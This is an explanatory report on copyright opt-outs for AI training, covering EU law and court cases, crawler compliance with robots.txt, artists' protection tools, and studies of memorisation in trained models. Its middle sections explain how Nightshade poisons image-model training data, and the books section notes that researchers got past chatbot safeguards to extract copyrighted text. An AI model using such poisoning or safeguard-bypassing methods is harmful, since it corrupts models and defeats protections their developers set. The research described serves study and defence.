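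On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on wider grounds, holding that the general exception, which does allow an opt-out, also covered the download. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the court required that software be able to interpret a reservation as well as read it, so that an automated process can leave the work out. The court judged this by the technology of 2021, when software could not reliably interpret the agency's terms. The terms also didn't mention text and data mining, so a machine would have had to work out whether they covered it. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the owner has to show that there was a machine-readable reservation, and the user has to show that it complied.

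Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Even if the appeal ruling stands, the same prose refusal might be valid for a picture downloaded today, and Open Future doubts that a court would rule the same way on identical facts from 2025. An Amsterdam court has required reservations that automated systems can detect and process, while a Danish court accepted a prohibition on an ordinary public web page.

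LAION's win doesn't help a company that trains on pictures from its list. The company can't rely on the research exception, so it has to check for refusals itself when it downloads the pictures.

The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether the general exception covers training generative models at all. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, addressed the question in November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considered it hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He discussed it anyway, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that the exception would not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm their owners. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

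### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a copyright policy, which includes identifying and respecting rights reservations, and to publish a summary of their training content. Both duties began in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

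A voluntary code of practice sets out the first duty in detail. According to the European Commission (2026), signatories have promised to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and to comply with other protocols chosen through an EU-level process. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The Commission was still working on the list of protocols in July 2026. In October, Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences, still complained in its submission *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools.

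The summary gives rights holders only rough notice that their work was used. Under the Commission's template, companies name the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material, which for a large company means the top 10%. A newspaper can check whether its domain is listed, but a songwriter who finds youtube.com on the list can't tell whether her song was copied, and neither can a photographer whose pictures are on a large hosting service. The summary is also published when the model is released, after the copying has taken place.

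### How many sites refuse, and which crawlers obey

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study led by Shayne Longpre, tracked the websites behind three large text collections. In April 2023, hardly any of these sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent file, the restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the collections and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

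Later counts covered different sets of sites, so they don't form a trend. By the end of 2023, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers. A 2025 study found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot. Ordinary sites opt out much less often. Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October for *Who sets the consent signal?* and found opt-outs on 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (the Czech Republic) of sites. Hardly any of them used the reservation protocol designed for the directive.

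Lawenda also compared each opt-out signal with the templates of web platforms to see who had written it. A platform's default setting produced 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Opt-outs appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform switched them on by default, but on at most 2.1% when customers had to do so themselves. The default came mainly from an online-shop platform, so a typical Czech opt-out covers a shop's product pages rather than an artist's portfolio.

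Lists of domains taken from Common Crawl also undercount refusals, because they leave out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains showed that such a list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

The big companies' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a six-month test in which nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' websites unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. The ninth visited once without requesting the file. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers that serve third-party AI assistants, and 20 never requested it.

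Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, watched 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites for 40 days. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. Bots complied less as the file became stricter. Crawlers that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most, search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers came in between. Impostors probably committed some of the apparent violations, since any bot can claim to be a well-known crawler.

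According to the analytics company ScalePost, 0.15% of a billion recent requests by the four big companies' crawlers were for robots.txt. This small share doesn't necessarily mean that the crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages.

Refusals have protected pictures less well than text, judging by one large public dataset. CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion picture links that researchers drew from Common Crawl, much as LAION did. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures to an English-language sample of CommonPool. They found that 60% of those pictures came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the software that downloads CommonPool's pictures obeys a refusal attached to an individual image but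 not the site's robots.txt. So a photographer who used robots.txt to block a whole site, which is the more usual way to refuse, would not have stopped that download.

### Four copies the owner doesn't control

Nearly all of these signals apply to a web address, so protecting a work at one address doesn't protect copies of it elsewhere. OpenAI conceded in a 2024 position paper that robots.txt is "an incomplete solution" because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears.

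A wedding photographer may block every AI crawler on her own site, but if a hotel puts one of her pictures on its blog, the robots.txt that applies is the blog's, or that of the company that stores the blog's pictures. CommonPool records the picture's address but not the address of the page it appeared on, so a developer can't easily read the hotel's terms. Her copyright notice may have survived in the caption, in the picture itself, or in the file's metadata, though websites often strip out metadata when someone uploads a picture. Lee and colleagues estimate that 122 million CommonPool pictures have a notice in at least one of those places. They seldom found it in more than one, so a developer who wanted to respect such notices would have to check all three.

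YouTube, unusually, has an opt-in for AI training. Since December 2024, a setting has allowed outside companies to train on a video, and it is off by default. If a fan uploads a song with the lyrics on screen, YouTube says that the song's rights holders must agree as well as the fan. YouTube can usually identify them because its Content ID system compares uploads with reference recordings that the labels supply. The setting doesn't stop a company from downloading the audio with YT-DLP, as Suno did.

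Opting out is difficult for film studios because other people may lawfully copy parts of their films. Copyright law often allows a critic to quote 40 seconds of a thriller in a video review, for example. The studio may be unable to have the clip removed, and the critic may be glad to let AI companies train on the channel. Studios keep the films themselves behind encryption on paid services, so crawlers find clips and trailers instead, and those are enough to teach a model what a character looks like.

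A novelist whose book is pirated has a stronger legal position than the photographer, even though pirate libraries don't pass on an author's refusal. A pirate site gives no lawful access in Europe, and Judge Alsup would not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. Since 2024 Penguin Random House has also printed a sentence on its copyright pages that reserves the work under Article 4, and it stays in the file unless somebody removes it. Under the Hamburg appeal court's test, a judge would ask whether software could have found that sentence and acted on it, which is much easier in 2026 than it was in 2021.

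Opt-outs tied to a web address work worst for photographers and illustrators. Other people repost their pictures whole, often without naming them, and anyone can lawfully view the copies, so the artists can't argue that a crawler lacked lawful access. Many also have no site of their own and depend on a platform's settings. These opt-outs work best for newspapers, which control the domains where most of their text appears and employ people who can keep a list of crawlers up to date.

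One possible solution is a registry that identifies a work by its content instead of its location. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a feasibility study funded by the European Commission found that opt-outs could be made effective by technology that identifies content even after people share, reformat or rename it. Creative Commons has also asked for an EU registry. Content ID already identifies recordings by their content on a single platform, YouTube. With a registry, a developer would still have to download each file before checking it, and somebody would have to settle competing claims to the same picture.

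### Sora 2: one rule for faces, another for characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025, with an opt-in rule for users' likenesses and an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters. Users had to record themselves in the app to appear in videos, and they could choose who used their likeness and withdraw it later. Copyrighted characters were available unless the owner objected. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about this rule and said it would not accept a single refusal covering a whole catalogue.

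Users promptly filled the app with videos of Pikachu and SpongeBob. On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that owners would get control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". The Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, responded that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'. Later that month CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include publishers and animation studios, told OpenAI that Japanese law generally requires prior permission and does not let a company avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards.

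The reversal changed what users could generate but did not affect what OpenAI had already trained on. A studio that said nothing could now expect the app to refuse requests for its characters, but the model had still learned from its films if OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI may have been able to change the rule so quickly because asking permission for the few thousand characters that people request by name is much less work than asking the owner of every training video. Disney agreed to license some of its characters to OpenAI that December.

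*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) argues for making opt-in the normal arrangement. Software would check each user's request against conditions set by owners, and would refuse it unless the owner had agreed. A singer might permit parodies but not advertisements. The researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a major record label and a film studio, and the scheme suits owners of famous names best. It would do little for a photographer whose pictures improved the model but whom users never mention.

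### Is opt-out fair?

The main argument for opt-out is the number of works involved. LAION's list has billions of pictures, most of them by people nobody could trace. If developers needed permission from each creator, they would drop those pictures and license from a few large catalogues, which would favour rich AI companies and big rights holders. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, calls the European opt-out balanced because developers need not license every item and owners keep a veto. Biga adds that copyright still applies to whatever the model generates, but acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners.

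Hutiri and colleagues argue that opt-out reverses copyright's normal rule, which requires permission first. They also think it is unworkable. An owner can't find every copy of a work or notify every AI company, and a refusal that arrives after training has no effect. If a developer then trains a second model on the first one's output, nobody can trace the original works. Developers also decide how to carry out refusals, so owners have to trust them.

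The objection about numbers is strongest for web pages and snapshots. It's much weaker for commercial recordings, stock photographs and published books, which have known sellers and, for books, ISBNs. A law could reasonably require opt-in for works on sale and keep opt-out for the rest, though it would need a rule for works that are on sale in one place and free to view in another.

In March 2026, the European Parliament urged new rules to protect creative works from AI training, and the Commission has since consulted on the use of copyrighted works in AI. Lawenda's figures put the refusal rate at 2% when owners must act and at 60% or more when the platform acts for them, which suggests that most people keep whatever setting they are given. Neither rate is therefore good evidence of whether owners agree to training.

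## Blocking, altering and marking works before they are collected

A refusal in robots.txt does nothing against a crawler that ignores it. Creators who expect that can take three kinds of technical measure before they publish:

- Blocking access: the server withholds the work from crawlers, whether or not their operators respect the owner's wishes.
- Altering the work: the creator changes the file slightly, so that people see or hear almost the same thing but a model that trains on it learns something wrong.
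- Marking the work: the creator hides something in it that can later show up in a model. A mark doesn't prevent training but may help to prove it.

### Blocking crawlers

The surest way for artists to keep their work from being collected is not to publish it, but few can realistically do that. For *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% had reduced how much they posted or expected to, and over half of that group thought posting less would seriously affect their careers.

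A website's host, the company that stores its pages or delivers them to visitors, can block bots while still admitting people. Every request arrives with a declared name and a network address. The host compares the name with a list of AI crawlers, checks whether the address belongs to the company named, and looks for behaviour unlike a person's, such as opening hundreds of pages a minute. It then sends the page, refuses, or sets a small test that an ordinary browser passes without the visitor noticing. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the customer chose to let them in.

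Blocking doesn't alter the work, so it doesn't reduce its quality. Its main weakness is that crawlers can pose as a person's browser. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of this in August 2025, which Perplexity disputed. In the United States, such a disguise may be grounds for a section 1201 claim, as in the Reddit case. Blocking also doesn't affect copies on other sites or pages that Common Crawl has already archived. As with opt-outs, newspapers benefit most. Musicians and video makers depend on platforms to do the blocking, and YouTube's defences didn't stop Suno.

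### Glaze: disguising a style

Altering a picture can mislead a model because image generators don't work on pixels directly. Stable Diffusion first converts a picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features, which capture things like shape, colour and texture. Small, carefully calculated changes to the pixels can give a picture quite different features while it still looks the same to a person.

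Glaze, which a University of Chicago team released free in March 2023, is meant to stop people from imitating a particular artist. An imitator usually takes a finished model and trains it a little further on that artist's work, a step called fine-tuning. Twenty pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card can be enough. Glaze prepares each picture in four steps:

1. It picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a cartoonist.
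2. An image model repaints the picture in that style and keeps the subject and layout.
3. Glaze searches for a faint pattern of pixel changes, called a cloak, that brings the original's features close to those of the repainted version. The two pictures differ mainly in style, so the changes mostly affect style.
4. It limits the cloak to a budget, using a measure of how different two pictures look to people.

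Glaze searches for the cloak δ that minimises ‖Φ(Ω(x,T)) − Φ(x+δ)‖² + α·max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0), where x is the picture, Ω(x,T) is the picture repainted in style T, and Φ extracts the features. LPIPS measures visible difference, and p is the budget for it. The second term is zero unless the cloak exceeds the budget, and α sets how heavily any excess counts.

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge imitations by models that had trained on cloaked pictures. At a budget of 0.05, the artists rated the protection successful about 93% of the time, compared with 5% without a cloak. They also counted a poor imitation as a success, since a forger can't sell it. The success rate fell only to 87% when three-quarters of the forger's pictures were uncloaked.

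The cloak is faint but sometimes visible. More than 92% of the artists would post work cloaked with a budget of 0.05, and a third would accept 0.2, at which anyone can see the cloak. One wrote that they were willing "to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection". Cloaking a picture took 1.2 minutes on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Nightshade: poisoning a word

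Nightshade, from the same Chicago group, targets the companies that train the original models. Shan, Ding and colleagues present it in *Nightshade* (2023) as a deterrent to scrapers that ignore opt-outs. It relies on a huge collection having relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a 600-million-picture subset of LAION-5B, only about 0.1% of captions contain the word "dog", and 0.04% contain "fantasy".

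Nightshade poisons the word "dog" by first having an image model generate typical pictures of something else, such as a cat. It then takes real photographs of dogs and changes their pixels, within a set limit, until the features a model extracts from them resemble those of the cat pictures. The captions still say "dog", and people still see dogs in the pictures. A model that trains on enough of them generates cats when users ask for dogs.

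In tests on four models, 70% to 80% of the results for the targeted word were wrong with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84% were wrong with 200. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt didn't avoid it. After 250 attacks on different words, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. Each poisoned picture took about 94 seconds to make.

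Those figures come from small training runs, in which models were either trained further on 100,000 new pictures or trained from scratch on a million. The number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of the same subject as that number grew. If that ratio held for the 600-million-picture collection, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 pictures. Producing that many would take a large, coordinated group, although a rare subject or little-known style would need far fewer.

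### How researchers removed the protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They cleaned the protected pictures with ordinary image-processing tools, then fine-tuned one model on the cleaned pictures and another on the unprotected originals. Paid online workers compared the two models' images without knowing which was which. They would prefer the images from the model trained on cleaned pictures half the time if cleaning had completely undone the protection, and almost never if the protection had held.

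The best cleaning method reached a median above 40% against every tool. Glaze did poorly even when nobody cleaned the pictures. Workers preferred the imitation from protected work 30% of the time, apparently because the researchers' fine-tuning program differed slightly from the one Glaze's designers used. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might discredit the tools, so the judges were not experts. They may miss faults that a painter would see, but most customers would miss them too.

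The Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 in response. It pointed out that the cleaning replaces many of the artist's own pixels with a model's guesses, which weakens the style along with the cloak. The cleaning damages faces and textured paintings most. It does less damage to flat colours, anime and cartoons, so artists who work in those styles are the least protected. The tools don't show how vulnerable a particular picture is, so artists can't easily find out.

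Anyone can download the protection tools, so a developer can run them on its own pictures, compare the versions before and after, and train a model to recognise and subtract the difference. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, flagged no clean ones, and removed the poison. It also worked against Glaze. By then, according to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times.

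Detection could help an artist who only wants to be left out of the training data, because a developer that finds a poisoned picture may discard it. It does not help if the developer cleans the picture and trains on it anyway.

By 2026, removing protection no longer required a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used unadapted general-purpose image models against six kinds of protection, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. Larger and newer models removed the protection better, so it will probably become less effective as image generators improve. The researchers also found that LightShed did badly on Mist, with viewers preferring pictures from a model trained on unprotected originals in more than 85% of comparisons. Only 15 people took part in that test, and they judged only pictures of cats, so it's weak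 evidence about paintings.

To design a cloak that would withstand cleaning, Pleimling and colleagues included their own cleaning model in the calculations of UnGANable, a tool that protects photographs of faces. Only 17% of the pictures stayed protected.

### Voices and music

Modern voice cloning can work from a few seconds of speech. The software turns the recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, then generates new speech to match. AntiFake, a 2023 tool, adds faint noise to a recording to make that description wrong. Its designers calculated the noise using several speech models at once, so that it would also work on models they hadn't seen. *AntiFake* reports a protection rate above 95% against five speech generators.

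Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside two other tools, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, in *De-AntiFake*. They cloned the voices of 25 speakers with up to six cloning systems and ran the clones through two speaker-verification programs, which check whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. The table shows the average share of clones that the programs accepted as genuine, with a range where the two differed.

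| Protection | Protected recording | After the best existing cleaning method | After Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

AntiFake resisted cleaning best. It did worse against two cloning systems that its noise was not tuned for, where between 33% and 46% of clones passed even without cleaning. Twenty listeners found that clones made from cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker. Designers intend the noise to be inaudible, but Fan and colleagues assume that a cloner may notice odd sounds in a protected file.

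Designers of newer voice-protection tools usually start by explaining why earlier ones fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, say that a developer can defeat the earlier tools with robust training, which teaches a model to disregard small disturbances. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) distinguishes between noise that disrupts cloning from a short sample and noise that disrupts fine-tuning on many recordings. Earlier work on disrupting fine-tuning assumed that the cloner would supply a transcript, but commercial services now need only the audio.

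Glaze still helps when most of an artist's pictures are unprotected, but someone who needs only a few seconds of speech to clone a voice can use one old, unprotected interview and ignore the protected recordings.

The best-known tool for music is HarmonyCloak, which protects instrumental pieces. Unlike Nightshade, which teaches a model something false, it is meant to keep the model from learning anything. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), HarmonyCloak adds noise that makes each stretch of music very easy to predict from the noisy stretches before it, within a limit meant to keep the noise inaudible. The penalty for wrong predictions then falls close to zero, so the model's weights hardly change and it picks up little of the piece's structure or style.

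HarmonyCloak's protective noise depends on a guess about the developer's model. The noise is calculated with a model that predicts the next stretch of music, but some music generators work by removing noise. Hönig and colleagues expected protections for sound to have the same weakness as those for pictures, because a developer can choose its training method after it has the files. A record label would also have to replace its whole catalogue on every service, and a developer could still use an old CD.

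### Video: many frames at once

A one-minute clip at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames. Cloaking them one by one at the speed of the original Glaze would take about 29 hours on a powerful graphics card, or a week on an ordinary processor, and it probably wouldn't work. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) explains that video generators compress neighbouring frames together, which removes changes calculated for single frames. Changes calculated for a whole video work better, but they are vulnerable to edits in timing and don't carry over to other videos, so the creator has to repeat the calculation for each one.

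Researchers have therefore looked for changes that affect movement. *VideoGuard* (2025) disturbs the consistency between frames so that an AI editor produces distorted results, and it uses a search method that needs less computing. Other work protects photographs that somebody might animate. As a video generator makes each later frame, it draws on sets of numbers that represent different parts of the reference photograph. *LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that pushing those sets slightly closer together severely degrades the resulting video.

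Computer-vision researchers held a competition on the problem at their ECCV conference in 2026. According to *KVeil* (2026), the winning entry, contestants had to add imperceptible changes to videos of people. The organisers then tested the videos in three ways:

- with a generator that the contestants knew about;
- after hidden processing or cleaning;
- with generators that the contestants had never seen.

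The second and third tests matter most, since a creator can't know which model a stranger will use or what the stranger will do to the file first. All these methods mainly protect people against somebody who edits or imitates their clips. The YouTube creators suing AI companies object instead that the companies used their videos, among millions of others, to train a general model.

### Why text is harder to alter

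A pixel's brightness is a number from 0 to 255, and nobody notices a change from 140 to 142. Words have no such in-between values, so readers can see when "grey" becomes "green" or "great". To mislead a model the way Nightshade does, a novelist would have to publish misleading sentences, which readers would also see. Writers can add odd or invisible characters, but developers can strip them out with routine cleaning. Writers therefore rely mainly on blocking, with marks and tests as a backup.

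A membership test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The usual test measures the model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions that training reduces. If a model predicts a passage unusually well, the passage may have been in its training data. The tester needs a fair comparison, because models also predict clichés and famous quotations well. Many companies also don't reveal the probabilities that the test uses.

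Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text work well only on models that memorise a lot. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried to make such training easier to detect by putting invented sentences into books, much as mapmakers used to draw nonexistent streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on the books and checked whether it predicted those sentences better than similar ones it had never seen. They chose at random which sentences to insert, which makes the comparison fair.

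When long traps were repeated many times, the test scored 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one trap from the training data and one from outside it, the test identifies the one from the training data three times out of four. That alone would hardly persuade a judge, but it might help an author answer the objection Amazon has raised against YouTube creators, that their case rests on guesswork. Once a suit is under way, access to the training data, like the labels' access to Suno's, provides much better evidence.

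Repeating a trap makes it detectable in a trained model but also exposes it to removal, since developers delete duplicates before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests fuzzy traps, which vary a little from one copy to the next. It also notes that traps make a text less readable. A web publisher can hide them from readers while leaving them for scrapers to collect, but they would be visible in a printed book. A developer who knows about traps can probably remove them.

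Creators in other media can mark their work too. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) shows that faint echoes hidden in training recordings can still be found in what a model generates. SIREN marks photographs so that their owner can detect whether someone used them to fine-tune an image generator. Pleimling and colleagues found that cleaning the images cut SIREN's detection rate from 99% to zero, even after they had adapted the marks to resist cleaning. Unlike provenance labels, which show viewers where a picture came from, these marks are evidence that a work was used in training.

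### Why image artists have tools but no lasting protection

Image artists have the best-known tools partly because pictures are easy to alter. A picture has millions of pixels that can be changed slightly, and an artist can process a file in minutes before posting it. It also helped that anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so the Chicago team could calculate cloaks against the same model that most imitators used. The threat was also easy to see, because people were sharing models that imitated named illustrators. Nearly nine in ten of the artists in the Glaze survey said they wanted to use the tool.

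Once someone has copied a picture, the artist can't add or improve protection on that copy. She can put a better cloak on the version on her own site, but the old version stays on the imitator's disk, on fan pages and in web archives. The imitator can wait for a better tool to remove the cloak and try again at no risk. In 2023 Glaze's designers warned that a future countermeasure could expose work that was protected at the time, and that scrapers had already collected many pictures by established artists.

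Hönig and colleagues conclude that such tools give a false sense of security and may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept back. The Glaze team replies that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too, and that avoiding harm today is worthwhile even if the protection later fails. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated cloak can't protect pictures that have already been copied, whereas an updated spam filter protects the whole inbox from then on.

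The tool can still stop an imitator who doesn't try to remove the cloaking from the pictures. It is most useful to a new artist who cloaks everything from the start, especially if their style is textured, and least useful to an illustrator with years of unprotected work online.

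## Whether a trained model contains copies of the works

Creators who couldn't keep their work out of a training set may still have a claim over the finished model. The developer copies the file of model weights onto every server that runs the model. If that file contains somebody's song, the developer is also copying the song, even in countries where it did no training. A judge could therefore find the training lawful and still find that the model infringes copyright. American judges can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which for a large model would mean scrapping a very expensive product.

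### Memorisation, resemblance and style

A model has memorised a work if it retains the work closely enough that somebody can generate it, or a recognisable part of it. Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting the work out of the model. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, treat extraction as the visible result of memorisation. They add that "memorisation" is a technical term, not a comparison with a student learning for an exam.

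Recovering a work from a model is good evidence that the model memorised it, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that the model did not, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or a filter may have blocked the output.

An output can resemble a work even if the model has not memorised it. Thousands of love songs share the same four chords, and tourists photograph the Eiffel Tower from the same spot. The user may have described an existing picture in detail. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat an article it fetched seconds earlier, even if its weights contain none of it.

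A style is common to many works. A model trained on thousands of blues recordings will generate twelve-bar songs, and no single recording is the source. To tell style from memorisation, one can ask whether the output would have been much the same without a given work in the training data. Retraining a large model to find out costs too much, so researchers usually look for details that neither the prompt nor the genre explains, such as an identical crease in a jacket or the same 50 words in the same order.

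Memorisation is a by-product of ordinary training. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly towards each work it processes, so a work that appears hundreds of times in the collection causes hundreds of these adjustments. Film posters, hit songs and much-quoted novels are therefore far more likely to be memorised than most people's work.

### Pictures

The best-known experiment on images is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They took the 350,000 most often repeated images in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. An image generator starts from random static, so 500 runs of one caption should give 500 different images. If many came out nearly alike, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared the result with the original.

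Software identified 94 near-identical copies, and checking by eye raised the total to 109, about 3 in every 10,000 of the pictures most likely to be memorised. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Imagen model on 500 unusual pictures from its training data and recovered three. Each of the three appeared only once in that data, so repetition is not strictly necessary for a picture to be recovered. The same test on Stable Diffusion recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures.

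In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, also from 2023, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues generated images from 9,000 randomly chosen captions, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used copy-detection software to compare them with 12 million of the training pictures. About 1.9% of the images scored above their threshold for copying. They counted any image containing an object that also appeared, essentially unchanged, in a training picture, so one copied sofa in an otherwise new living room was enough. They searched only a small part of the training data, so they probably missed some copies.

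Both papers tested a model from 2022. Developers now routinely remove duplicate images from the training data, which reduces memorisation, so neither rate describes a current image generator.

### Video and songs

Video models have less training material than image models, which makes copying more likely. In *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024), Aimon Rahman, Malsha Perera and Vishal Patel distinguish copying what the frames look like from copying how things move, since a clip can repeat the movement of a training video with a different person in it. They also criticise the usual quality score for video models, which measures how closely generated clips match real ones statistically. A model that reproduces its training clips scores very well, so a developer who tunes a model for the score may accidentally encourage copying.

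The systems in that study were research models, many trained on small datasets, so the results may not apply to commercial generators such as Sora or Veo.

For their 2025 paper *Bob's Confetti*, Jaechul Roh and colleagues prompted Suno and YuE, a music generator that anyone can download, with text based on the lyrics of well-known songs. The prompts contained no notes, but the generated songs closely matched the originals in melody and rhythm and scored highly on software that recognises cover versions. The effect appeared across genres and languages. During training, these models process words together with the sound of somebody singing them, so lyrics can lead a model to reproduce the melody.

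The researchers also gave Google's Veo 3 text based on Eminem's "Lose Yourself", with no description of a scene. It generated a video of a hooded rapper in a dim city, much like the official music video. This is weaker evidence than the songs, because many rap videos show a hooded man in a dark street and Veo may have been following the genre. The songs' melodies are harder to explain that way, because a composer could set the same words to many different tunes.

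### Books

Text is the easiest medium to test because software can compare words exactly. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested more than a dozen downloadable language models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 paper. They worked through each book like this:

1. They cut out a passage of 100 tokens, roughly 75 words.
2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and read off the probability that it assigned to each of the next 50.
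3. They multiplied those 50 probabilities together, which gives the chance that the model would continue the book word for word.
4. They moved a little further along and repeated the calculation until they reached the end.

For a model to have at least a 50% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly, it must give the correct token a probability of at least about 98.6% on average, because 0.986⁵⁰ is about 0.5. If the average were 10%, a reasonable figure for ordinary prose, the chance of reproducing the whole passage would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Luck and general skill at predicting English don't explain a chance above 50%.

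Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, passed the 50% mark for 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. For a Meta model of similar size from the year before, the Harry Potter figure was 4.4%. In a later version of the paper, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole Harry Potter book when given only the opening words of the first chapter. Most models had not memorised most of the books.

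In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found that nobody had extracted more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books from Meta's models. J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff, and the case might have looked quite different with her book in evidence.

Commercial chatbots have filters that a downloaded model lacks. In *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of a book they could extract from four of these chatbots in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For the first Harry Potter book, the share was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4% with GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards to extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. All four are 2025 models that their makers have since replaced.

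### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | The 350,000 most repeated pictures, 500 tries each | A near-identical picture | 109 pictures, or 0.03% |
| Somepalli and colleagues | Images from 9,000 random captions | One copied object was enough | 1.9% of images |
| *Frame by Familiar Frame* | Research video models | The look or the movement of a training clip | No single rate |
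| *Bob's Confetti* | Chosen well-known songs | Close match in melody and rhythm | No single rate |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | Passages from books, in downloadable models | The next 50 tokens exactly, at least half the time | 42% of the first Harry Potter book, 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Whole books, in commercial chatbots | Long, nearly exact stretches | 4% to 96% of the first Harry Potter book |

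The rates in the table depend heavily on how each study measured copying, so they don't establish that books are in much more danger than pictures. The two picture studies used the same version of the same model, yet their rates differ by a factor of about 60. Carlini and colleagues reported a share of training pictures and counted only near-identical copies, while Somepalli and colleagues reported a share of generated images and counted a match on a single object.

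The prompts also gave the models different amounts of help. A caption contains little information about where each pixel goes. Cooper and colleagues supplied half of every 100-token passage in their main test, while Ahmed and colleagues gave the chatbots only a short opening and asked them to continue. Researchers chose famous songs and novels because they expected to find copies of them. A tune can still be recognisable with several notes changed, but one wrong word ends an exact text match.

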